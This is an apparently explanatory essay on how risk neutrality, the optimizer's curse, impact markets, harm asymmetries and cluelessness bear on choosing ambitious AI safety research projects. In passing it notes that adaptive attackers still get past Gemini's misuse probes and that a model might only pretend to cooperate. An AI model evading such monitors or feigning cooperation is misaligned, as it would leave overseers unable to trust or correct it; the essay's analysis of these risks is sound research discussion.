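# When ambitious AI safety research can do harm: risk neutrality and the unilateralist's curse

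## Why are people who want to do good told to take long shots?

People do AI safety research to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The field includes alignment, or getting systems to do what people intend, and more modest work such as building filters that catch dangerous requests. Many researchers in AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits chose this work because they want to do as much good as they can. People with that aim often hear the advice to pick a project that could matter enormously, even if it will probably fail. A well-known version of this advice is *Be more ambitious*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good.

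The advice to take long shots is easiest to defend when the worst result is a wasted year. Some safety projects could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried them. When several well-meaning people can each start such a project alone, harmful ones go ahead too often, a tendency known as the unilateralist's curse. The effect of these problems on the advice is easier to see after considering the case where failure does no harm.

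### Expected value and variance

Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. One will certainly produce 8 units of good. The other has a 10% chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces nothing. A unit could be a life saved, or anything else where two units are twice as good as one.

A project's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. The long shot's expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, and the safe project's is 8. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, so they choose the long shot even though it has a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

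Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around the expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from that value. Here it is 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 900, which gives a standard deviation (the square root) of 30, three times the expected value. The safe project has a variance of zero. Researchers use "high-variance" more loosely, for any project whose possible results differ widely in value. A risk-neutral person doesn't favor such projects for their variance, and would choose the safe option if it produced 11 units.

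A 90% chance of achieving nothing looks less alarming across a whole field. If a thousand researchers each take the long shot, about a hundred will succeed, producing around 10,000 units in total, compared with 8,000 from a thousand safe projects. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that the long shots produce less in total than the safe projects is under 2%. Most of the researchers will still achieve nothing, but the people who benefit have no reason to care which ones succeeded.

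### Why caution about one's own life need not carry over

Most people would turn down a bet like this with their own income, and they would often be right to. *Salary or startup?* (80,000 Hours, 2012) uses figures that the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward collected on thousands of venture-backed American startups. Founding teams came away with shares worth $9.2 million on average, but about two thirds got less than $1 million. Hall and Woodward then calculated the guaranteed payment that a founder would value as much as the gamble. The faster extra money loses its value to the founder, the smaller that payment is. It would be the full $9.2 million if every extra dollar were worth the same to the founder, but under standard estimates of risk aversion it falls by over 90%, to less than $1 million.

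People have reason to avoid long shots with their own money because of diminishing marginal utility. A first house does its owner far more good than a second. But when a donor buys vaccines, the tenth goes to a tenth child, who needs it as much as the first child did. 80,000 Hours therefore treats a $1,000 donation as about as worthwhile as a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000, as long as the sums are small compared with the cause's total funding.

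As with income, losing a reputation hurts a researcher more than doubling it helps, because they need enough of it to win the next job or grant. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun praised people whose ambitious safety research has not worked out, and remarked that they will have received neither riches nor accolades, even from close peers. Researchers bear the personal cost of a failed long shot, so they can sensibly keep savings and a backup plan. They can still sensibly choose a risky project, because most of the benefit of a success goes to strangers.

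"Nearly risk-neutral" is the better description, though, because money for good causes also has diminishing returns. Tomasik (2013) guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good in his hands as $1 million, since he would run out of excellent charities to fund. 80,000 Hours would take a 20% chance of $20 million in donations over a certain $2 million, but doubts it would be wise to take a 20% chance of $10 billion over a certain $2 billion. The expected sums in the second comparison are equal, so even slightly diminishing returns count against the gamble. This is consistent with risk neutrality about good done, as long as the calculation uses the good that the money does rather than the amount of money.

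### Four reasons for ambition, and a condition

The arithmetic above is the first of four reasons 80,000 Hours gives for aiming high. Its own example compares an option that will save 200 people if it works, but has only one chance in ten of working, with an option that is 90% likely to save ten people. The first is better because it saves 20 people on average, while the second saves nine.

Another reason is that outcomes are skewed. In research and entrepreneurship, a few people account for a large share of what everyone achieves. In the startup figures, about 2% of firms produced roughly half of all founders' wealth gains. When outcomes are this skewed, most of a path's expected value comes from its few best scenarios, so comparing only the typical results of two careers misses most of the difference between them.

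Trying a long shot also has information value. People may discover an unexpected talent for it, and if they find that it won't work, they can usually go back to something like their old position. This argument holds only where failure is easy to reverse.

The last reason is that other people avoid long shots, so fewer people are already pursuing the good ones. A government official who funds five failures will probably lose the job, but will get at most a modest raise for a big success. 80,000 Hours also cites a study in which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerated more risk in the medical research it funded, seemed to get better results than the more conservative US National Institutes of Health. The study is suggestive for medicine and weaker evidence about other fields. An idea can also be neglected because the people who examined it thought it harmful.

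All four reasons depend on accurate estimates of the odds. In the example, the long shot beats the safe project only if its chance of success is above 8%. In one survey, more than 75% of top-division American college basketball players expected to play professionally, but about 2% did. A researcher who was equally overconfident and put a project's chances at 10% would be choosing an expected 0.3 units over a certain 8. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this problem and adds that when estimates are uncertain, the option that looks best will probably turn out worse than it looked. It still thinks underconfidence is the more common mistake among people trying to do good.

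The guide attaches a condition to this advice: "limit downsides, then target upsides". It tells readers to picture the worst 10% of scenarios for each path. If they find a serious risk, they should change the plan to reduce it, as Bill Gates did by keeping open the option of returning to Harvard if Microsoft failed. If they can't reduce it enough, they should drop the path. The guide is stricter about harm to the world than about harm to oneself. It recommends avoiding projects that might have a large negative impact, as opposed to merely achieving little, and gives both moral and practical reasons for the extra caution. Readers should then rank the remaining paths by how well they could go.

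That order makes sense for someone choosing among careers, most of which could do little damage to the world. It is harder to apply in a field where many of the most promising projects carry some risk of harm, because following it strictly would rule them out.

### An incremental project and a high-variance one

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to catch users who ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can read every request and flag the bad ones, but that may double the cost of running the system. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier whose input is the numbers the first model computes internally while processing a request. Existing probes did badly on very long inputs, where the harmful passage may be a small part of the text. One of the new designs uses the highest score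 that any single word or word-fragment receives, instead of the average, so that harmless text cannot lower the score.

The researchers then combined the two methods by running the probe first and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. One such combination did better on the test data than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. However, the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the filter. This is good incremental work with a fairly narrow range of possible results. If the designs had failed, Google would have been left with worse or more expensive monitoring.

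In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI had a much larger goal, which was to find a way to understand completely how a language model computes its answers. In an ordinary model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve many unrelated functions. The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the connection strengths to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then cut the model down to the smallest part that could still do the task, which they call a circuit.

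These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones the researchers found in ordinary models of similar overall performance. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a quote has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow every step. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that longer lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Longer lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

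OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet", which seems right. Gao and colleagues have not kept the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero connections, and they think sparse models will probably never match the most capable systems. They hope instead to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but have only preliminary results. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the same line of research, acknowledges that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible. Success would still be very valuable, because someone who knew why a safety method worked could tell when it was about to fail and check whether a model was only pretending to cooperate.

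Other specialists have considered the same bet and declined it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who also co-authored the Gemini probe paper, explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards work it can test on today's models. Two risk-neutral people can still disagree about this bet because they have different estimates of the chance of success and the value of partial success.

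They may also disagree about how neglected such bets are. Arb Research, in its review of technical safety work in 2025, put the number of people adjusting models' behaviour through further training at over 500, most of them in company teams. Braun thinks that jobs and funding both push researchers away from ambitious problems. One commenter on his post agreed about jobs but disputed the point about funding. In another reply, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving counted around $40 million in a year for mathematical work towards stronger guarantees of safety. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grantmaker has also promised up to that amount to Resolution, a new nonprofit, which plans a portfolio of research bets, "all of which could fail". A portfolio helps a good deal if the bets are independent. With ten bets at 10% each, the chance that at least one succeeds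 is about 65%. Money for long shots in AI safety is evidently less scarce than the general advice suggests, though people able to judge them may still be hard to find.

### The zero in the example

Safety projects of either kind can do harm in three main ways. Capabilities spillover is an advance in what AI systems can do that results from safety work. For example, a better account of how networks compute could help a company train stronger ones. An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, and it is one reason Resolution intends to publish openly only after checking whether a result could also be used for harm. False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not support. A company might get it from a tidy circuit diagram that omits the part that matters.

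Braun's praise excluded efforts that were likely to be actively harmful, and 80,000 Hours similarly tells readers to discard dangerous options before ranking the rest. Once those are gone, a researcher facing a 90% chance of failure can score failure as zero and take the long shot with a clear conscience. That score assumes that a failed safety project wastes only the effort people put into it.

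## What changes when a failed project can do harm?

Suppose the long shot from the earlier example still has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of good, but also has a chance p of leaving the world 100 units worse off. Its expected value is now 10 − 100p. A risk-neutral person still ranks projects by expected value, but the ranking may change. The long shot is worth less than the certain 8 units once p is above 2%, and it is worse than doing nothing once p is above 10%.

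With a threshold of 2%, a small error in estimating p can change which project looks better. If the possible loss is 1,000 units instead of 100, the long shot has the lower expected value once p exceeds 0.2%, and few researchers could say whether their project's chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in a hundred.

Having many researchers try doesn't make the long shot a better choice either. If a thousand researchers take long shots that each have a 3% chance of harm, about a hundred will succeed and about thirty will do damage. The net total is around 7,000 units, compared with 8,000 from the safe projects. If the bets are independent, a funder with ten of them still has a 65% chance of at least one success, but now also has a 26% chance of at least one disaster.

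A project can also do harm by succeeding. The computer scientist Wei Dai makes this argument in a passage reprinted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and governments, who would probably delay a system's release until researchers had solved them. Solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders would overlook. If Dai is right about a given project, the 100 units in the calculation is too high, and the true value might even be negative.

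### Spread helps only if someone can discard the bad results

A wide range of possible results is an advantage to anyone who can keep the good ones and throw away the bad ones. To see how large the advantage is, let X be a project's result, and suppose it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and spread s, where s is the standard deviation. Someone who can discard bad results gets X when it is positive and zero otherwise. On average they get

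E[max(0, X)] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

Here E means the average over all possible results, and φ(z) is the height at z of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the share of that curve's area to the left of z, so Φ(m/s) is the probability that the project turns out well. The first term is the mean multiplied by that probability. The second term is there because the results the person keeps are, on average, better than the mean.

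A project with m = −1 does harm on average. To someone who can discard the harm, it is worth 0.08 with a spread of 1 and 0.76 with a spread of 3. A dependable project with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5 is worth only 0.54 to the same person. But if nobody can discard the harm, the first project is worth −1 whatever its spread, and the dependable one is clearly better.

Researchers can sometimes discard a failure before it does harm. When Google's researchers tested designs for the Gemini probes, they could drop any that did badly on the test data, losing some time. More generally, a researcher who recognizes a danger early enough can stop a project before release, but nobody can recall a dangerous method that other people have already downloaded.

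### One-sided rewards

The harm a project does often has little effect on the career of the person who ran it. A researcher whose project succeeds gets papers and job offers. One whose project fails gets neither, but usually loses nothing more if the failure also did damage, because the damage falls on other people and is hard to trace. Failure is still bad enough for a career to put many researchers off long shots. But harmless and harmful failures affect their careers about equally, so a researcher choosing between two long shots has little personal reason to prefer the safer one. A funder who points to the successes in a portfolio is in a similar position.

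Impact markets would make this incentive much stronger. *Impact Markets*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to venture capital for charity. The founder of a charitable project sells shares in it, called impact certificates, to investors who want a profit. If the project works, a foundation buys the certificates from the investors. This is meant to make investors compete to find good projects early.

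*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) points out that an extremely harmful project's certificates end up worth nothing, the same as a useless project's. A commenter on the essay imagines a project that is harmful on balance but has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will sell for $1 million. Investors should pay about $100,000 for them today, even if they all agree that the project is a bad idea. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, can't fix this because $100,000 is the correct price.

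One proposed fix is for foundations to pay for the good a project did or the good people should have expected from it at the start, whichever is lower. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would be enough. A certificate's price depends on the most generous future buyer, so careful foundations can't offset a careless one. Foundations would also judge the original odds after seeing a success, when hindsight makes the gamble look wiser than it was.

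Insurance deals with the incentive more directly. Suppose a project is equally likely to save one life or to kill two people. Investors would expect payment for half a life saved. An insurer who had to cover the deaths would charge for one expected death, which is more than the investors stand to gain, so they wouldn't fund the project. This works for moderate harms, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

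A team building an impact market replied that it had spent most of a year thinking about the downsides, that prize contests already reward only success, and that a market would bring far more people into the search for good projects. Those benefits may be real, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt call their negative verdict tentative. They explain why the market would encourage harmful projects but don't estimate how many would follow. They think ordinary charitable funding has a milder version of the problem, since a project needs only one willing funder. But a grantmaker who pays in advance can at least subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit before deciding.

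### Are vast harms as likely as vast benefits?

The advice to be ambitious relies on the idea that a few projects do vastly more good than the rest, a pattern called a heavy right tail. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that the usual reasons for believing this are also reasons to expect a heavy left tail, where a few projects do vastly more harm than the rest.

If they are right, we can't judge a type of work by its best examples. A field where 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and one does 200 units of harm is worse than no field at all, even though almost everyone in it is doing good. Preventing the harmful project would do more good than the other 99 combined.

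One of their arguments starts from the fact that a project's effect is often the product of many factors. The effect of a new software tool, for example, might be the number of users times how often they use it times the good done by each use. When many independent factors are multiplied, the results can differ by orders of magnitude. But multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, so this argument supports a left tail only if some factor can be negative, as when each use of the tool does a little damage. The harm then grows with the number of users, just as the good would have.

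How much this matters depends on how likely a project is to do harm instead of good. Suppose that probability is q, and the average benefit and average harm are both of size M. The project's expected value is then M(1 − 2q), so a 5% chance of harm reduces it by only a tenth. The project is still well worth doing, even though the worst possible harm is as large as the greatest possible benefit. At a 5% chance of harm, the average harm would have to be about 20 times as large as the average benefit before the project stopped being worthwhile.

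Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that someone who takes on a project may crowd out a more competent person who would otherwise have done it, and that the resulting harm can be as large as the benefit of success would have been. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an AI example in a 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*. A new alignment method might excite people enough that they try it instead of another approach. If the new method fails and the other approach would have worked, the new method's inventors have done tremendous harm.

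A sound project can displace someone who would have done better, but the loss can't exceed what that person would have achieved. If they had a 15% chance of producing the same 100 units, and the researcher who takes their place has a 10% chance, the world loses 5 units on average. If both can work on the problem, there is no such loss.

Historical examples of huge successes and disasters are harder to interpret. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* suggests that because people search for what works and slowly abandon what doesn't, they will find some outstanding projects even if the underlying distribution has no heavy tail. People also tend to expand good projects and close bad ones, which should limit the harm unless the damage is irreversible or nobody notices it. Kokotajlo and Oprea are right that zero is not the worst case, but the left tail could be much lighter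 than the right one in fields where people can see and undo their mistakes. AI safety research has less of that protection when the harm comes from publishing something or from a false belief that a system is safe.

### Why the best-looking project is probably overrated

A researcher usually chooses a project after considering several. Even if the estimate of each project's value is unbiased, meaning that its possible errors average out to zero, the estimate for the chosen project will tend to be too high. This is because the project that looks best is often one whose benefits the researcher overestimated or whose dangers they underestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

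Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The estimate for the truly best option is correct on average, and the winning estimate is at least as high. But the winner's true value can't be higher than the best option's. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change the ranking.

Smith and Winkler measured the gap for equally good options with independent errors of the same size. Someone choosing between two options should expect to overestimate the winner by 0.56 standard deviations of the error. The figure is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about two for thirty. The gap shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For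 three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raises the overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer's curse affects the estimate and not necessarily the decision (*The optimizer's curse*, 2026). If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option that looks best is still the best choice, but the chooser should expect less from it than its estimate.

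Choosing the project with the highest estimated benefit can be a mistake when some estimates are much less reliable than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulates a donor choosing among 30 charitable projects. The true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, so about half the projects do harm. The errors in the donor's estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. A donor who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative project 93% of the time. Choosing the grounded project with the highest estimate instead would save nearly twice as many lives on average.

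Donors can correct for this by shrinking each estimate toward a prior, which is what they would have expected before examining the project. The corrected figure is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior. The estimate's weight is 1/(1 + r²), where r is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true effects. In titotal's model, that weight is 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones, and the prior is zero, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded project and 50 for a speculative one. Donors who rank projects by the corrected figures choose a grounded project about 90% of the time and do better than they would with any of the simpler strategies.

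In the same model, a speculative project with a promising estimate of 250 lives still has about a 29% chance of doing harm after the correction. For a grounded project with the same estimate, the chance is below one in 100,000.

Karnofsky had used this reasoning against speculative claims in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). If the prior for a project's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims the project is worth X with a standard error of X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, so when the error grows with the claim, a more extravagant claim eventually makes the project less attractive.

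That result depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, under which a true value of 10 is almost impossible. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, as the case for ambition assumes, a large estimate is more credible than Karnofsky's formula implies. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that corrections of this kind may be especially sensitive to the choice of prior when people have already selected the winners. Donors comparing health charities can consult trials, but safety researchers rarely learn the true effect of past projects, so they have little evidence for estimating either the prior or the usual size of their errors. They can still discount a rough estimate more than a careful one, and re-examine the winning project before starting it.

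Comparing projects can also hide a mistake that they share. If a researcher overestimates how much companies will use safety findings, every project will look too good by a similar amount. Smith and Winkler note that shared errors reduce the overestimate that comes from choosing the option that looks best, because they don't raise one option above another. The ranking may be right even though the top project is worse than doing nothing.

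## Should possible harm count for more than an equal benefit?

Even after correcting for these errors, a researcher may have a project that is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 90 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 90 = 5, so a risk-neutral researcher with no better option should go ahead.

Many people would still hesitate. Some think that causing harm is worse than failing to help. Others want to protect the world from the worst outcomes, or to avoid being the person who made things worse. Because their reasons differ, these people might all turn down this project but disagree about the next one.

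### Causing harm and failing to help

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they think doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. Almost all other moral philosophers disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. But a researcher who runs the test project may help people as well as harm them, so the relevant comparison is between harming and helping. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) follows the philosopher Shelly Kagan in describing a second asymmetry: reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to give them an equally large benefit. In a case from Philippa Foot, a driver rushing to save five people from the tide can reach them only by running over someone on the path. The second asymmetry would explain why most people think the driver should stop.

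One way to apply this under uncertainty is to multiply each unit of harm by a weight w before taking the average. The test project is then worth 50 − 45w, which is negative once w is above 1.11, so even a small extra weight on harm can be enough to reject it. A project with a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 90 units of harm would still be acceptable with a much larger weight. If harm counts ten times as much as benefit, it is worth 95 − 45 = 50.

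A constraint on harming people can plausibly cover accidental harm to strangers nobody can identify. A driver who fatally hits someone without noticing has still killed her, and so has a poisoner whose victim dies despite a 20% chance of surviving. MacAskill and Mogensen also describe a pair of enchanted dice that pay a dollar to whoever rolls them, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. They think that someone who accepts the usual constraints clearly shouldn't roll, even though the victim is unknown.

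Harm from research usually depends on other people's choices, as when a company uses a published safety method to train a stronger model. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the defense that only the company does the harm. That defense is especially weak when the researcher could easily have predicted what the company would do.

However, a constraint that covers every unintended harm would forbid almost everything. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, and can thereby change which children they conceive. Some of those children will grow up to cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. The lives saved don't simply cancel the deaths, because on MacAskill and Mogensen's account, doing harm has a special moral weight that doing good lacks. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) also reports this point. People would therefore have to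 do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd, and think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. Unruh's doctoral thesis defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm against the same challenge.

A researcher can leave that dispute open here, because the test project's harm is foreseeable. The size of the benefit needed to justify that harm matters more. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. The philosopher Frances Kamm points out that with five people on each track, the bystander clearly shouldn't turn it. At 100 units against 90, the test project is much closer to Kamm's case. A researcher who accepts the constraint should pass up the project and look for one whose likely benefits are far larger than its likely harms.

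### Caution about the state of the world

Someone can also reject the gamble because they care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about reaching good ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this attitude called risk-weighted expected utility. When there are two possible outcomes and the better one has probability p, the value of the gamble is

worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

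R(p) rises from 0 to 1 as p does. In between, it equals p for a risk-neutral person and is lower for a risk-averse person. When there are more than two outcomes, ranked from worst to best, each increase in value from one outcome to the next is multiplied by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as the better of the two.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. If her risk function is R(p) = p^1.5, then R(0.5) is about 0.35, so the gamble is worth only about 35 species to her. She therefore prefers the certain 49, even though extra species have no diminishing returns for her.

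If nothing else about the world is uncertain, the test project is worth −90 + 0.35 × 190, or about −23, to someone with the same attitude. But other things are uncertain, and that can make the project's value positive. Suppose that without the project the world is equally likely to end up with 0 or 1,000 units of good. The outcomes in each row below are equally likely.

| Choice | Possible totals for the world | Risk-weighted value |
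|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 or 1,000 | 354 |
| Project that does good when things go badly, and harm when they go well | 100 or 910 | 386 |
| Project whose success is unrelated to how things go | −90, 100, 910 or 1,100 | 344 |
| Project that does good when things go well, and harm when they go badly | −90 or 1,100 | 331 |

The first of the three projects works like insurance, so a risk-averse person should want it. A safety method that helps mainly when AI systems would otherwise be dangerous might be like the first project. A method that mostly helps careful companies and gives reckless ones false confidence would be more like the third.

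Pettigrew shows that the same attitude can have alarming results when the stakes are larger. In his model, humanity might have a billion very happy years, worth 10^19 units, or a billion miserable ones, worth −10^19. He gives the happy future a 1 in 100,000 chance and the miserable one a 1 in 10 million chance. The other possibilities are extinction within a century and a mediocre future, which is by far the most likely. By expected value, a donation that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of very happy life.

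With R(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of (10^−5)^1.5, or about 3 × 10^−8. The miserable future gets 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^−7, so it counts nearly five times as much as the happy future despite being a hundred times less likely. A person with this attitude to risk should therefore rank hastening a painless extinction above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing extinction.

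Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to act on this, and says he doesn't know whether to give up the risk-averse theory or one of the other assumptions. The ranking also depends on the inputs, and would reverse if the happy future were three times as good as the miserable one is bad. Still, the model makes it hard to treat this kind of risk aversion as ordinary prudence. A researcher who is risk-averse in this way should first ask how a project affects the very worst futures, and can't assume that preventing extinction is the cautious choice.

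Even a risk-neutral researcher may owe some caution to the people who would bear the harm. Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers below a dangerous stretch, where a fall would badly injure all of them. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that when we might harm the people we choose for, we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. He doesn't give them a veto, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people think them too dangerous.

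### Caution about one's own record

A researcher might instead be averse to risk in the difference they personally make. If they apply the same formula to that difference, they will value the test project at −23 whatever happens elsewhere. They would therefore refuse even the version that works like insurance, although it raises the world's average from 500 to 505 and its worst outcome from 0 to 100.

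In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, with figures added here, the world will contain 10 units of good if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 units either way, for a total of 20 on heads or 10 on tails. Option B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails, for a total of 10 or 30. Both options have a 50% chance of a total of 10, but otherwise B gives 30 and A gives 20, so anyone who cares about the total should choose B.

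Now suppose that someone values their own contribution at its square root, a standard way to model risk aversion. Option A is worth √10, or about 3.2, to them, and option B is worth half of √30, or about 2.7. They choose A, which guarantees that they achieve something but gives everyone else a worse prospect.

When several people think this way, they can also be certain to do less good overall. Imagine two people who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does harm equal to losing half a life. A risky one saves four lives or none, and if both people choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. With the same square-root attitude, both choose safe projects, which together do as much good as saving three lives, even though two risky projects would have been certain to save four.

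People naturally want their work to have meant something, and a failed long shot can feel like a wasted career. Greaves and colleagues reply that if the meaning is meant to come from benevolence, it makes little sense to pursue it in a way that is worse for others. They admit that their argument from collective cost isn't conclusive, and they leave open whether morality includes more than benevolence. A researcher can therefore still refuse the test project on the grounds that imposing the harm would be wrong. But choosing a small, dependable project over a better long shot only to be sure of achieving something puts the researcher's record ahead of other people's interests.

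### Removing serious downsides first

80,000 Hours gives practical reasons for removing serious downsides first. We can separate these from the moral reasons by supposing that the researcher knew for certain that the odds were even and that the figures of 100 and 90 included every effect.

Most of the practical reasons for giving harm more weight would disappear. Overconfidence matters because overestimating the chance of success by three percentage points is enough to make this project look worthwhile when it isn't. Unknown effects matter because good intentions are poor evidence of good results. Some social programs meant to reduce crime, for example, seem to increase it. Lasting damage matters partly because it removes the chance to learn and try again. If a cheap pilot study could reveal whether the project would help or harm, the researcher could proceed only if it would help. That would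 raise the average value from 5 units to 50, before subtracting the cost of the pilot.

All of these reasons are compatible with maximizing expected value. They support lowering the estimate or gathering more information first, and they weaken as the evidence improves. Someone who would still refuse if they knew the exact odds must be relying on a moral constraint or risk aversion.

The rule makes sense when estimates are poor and safer projects are almost as good. Otherwise, following it can mean losing a lot of expected value. A researcher who dropped every project with a serious downside would reject even the one with a 95% chance of success, giving up an expected 90.5 units.

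### When even the sign is unknown

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can say whether a project does more good than harm once all its distant effects count. Research on keeping AI systems under human control might prevent a disaster, but it might also make companies complacent, and its largest effects could be ones nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that such unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which people can at least describe the outcomes they are comparing.

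Suppose that any chance of success between 40% and 60% fits the evidence for the test project, and nothing favors one figure over another. The project's expected value could be anywhere from −14 to 24, and picking 5 because it is in the middle would be arbitrary. Adding 5 units of guaranteed good wouldn't settle whether the expected value is positive, because the range would still run from −9 to 29.

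DiGiovanni (2026) sets out the argument in *Cluelessness*. To prefer an action because it is better for everyone, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. They have no such reason if their picture of the consequences is too coarse, and it is always too coarse when they count every consequence, however remote. Concern for the overall good would then give nobody a reason to prefer one action to another.

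One common reply is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which is larger is no reason to think they are exactly equal, and that discovering a new effect would upset the balance. Another reply is that people's intuitions about what helps are at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that these intuitions may be weak evidence, but thinks it is unclear how to weigh them against everything else. This part of the argument seems less secure, since people often have to act on best guesses that they can't fully defend. DiGiovanni expects new criticism to be most useful on this part and on the first step.

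Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe a competition that drew 76 essays in response to the argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people can rule out some options even when they can't find the best one. For example, whatever the chance of success, a half-sized version of the test project that also wastes one unit on overheads has a lower expected value than tossing a coin to choose between the full project and nothing. This doesn't tell the researcher whether to run the full project.

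Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favors an option. One version takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, the test project would score 5/19, or about 0.26, which is weak support. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the ends of such ranges are too vague for the measure to give clear answers. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

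In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues explore a different response, which is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about. A researcher might then choose a project for its effect on cyberattacks over the next few years and ignore its effect on the distant future. DiGiovanni doubts that the best-justified versions of this idea would give much guidance, because even among the distant effects, some look good for particular people and others look bad.

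If DiGiovanni is right, the overall good gives the researcher no more reason to drop the test project than to run it, because doing nothing also has unknown effects. Other values can still guide the choice, and DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion. A constraint against causing foreseeable harm could also guide it, and would count against this project.

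## How much does safety research speed up AI capabilities?

The examples so far use invented odds and sizes of harm, but people have tried to estimate the real figures for capabilities spillover. The best-known attempt concerns a safety method that helped turn language models into ChatGPT. Estimates of how much it sped up AI progress range from a few days to a few months.

### How spillover happens

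Safety work can speed up capabilities by making products more useful. Customers want a system that does what they ask, so a better alignment method can bring in more revenue, which pays for stronger models. A finding about how networks compute can also suggest a better design. A safety benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks, can give developers a target they reach just by building a more capable model. And people who join a company to work on safety sometimes help train its strongest systems.

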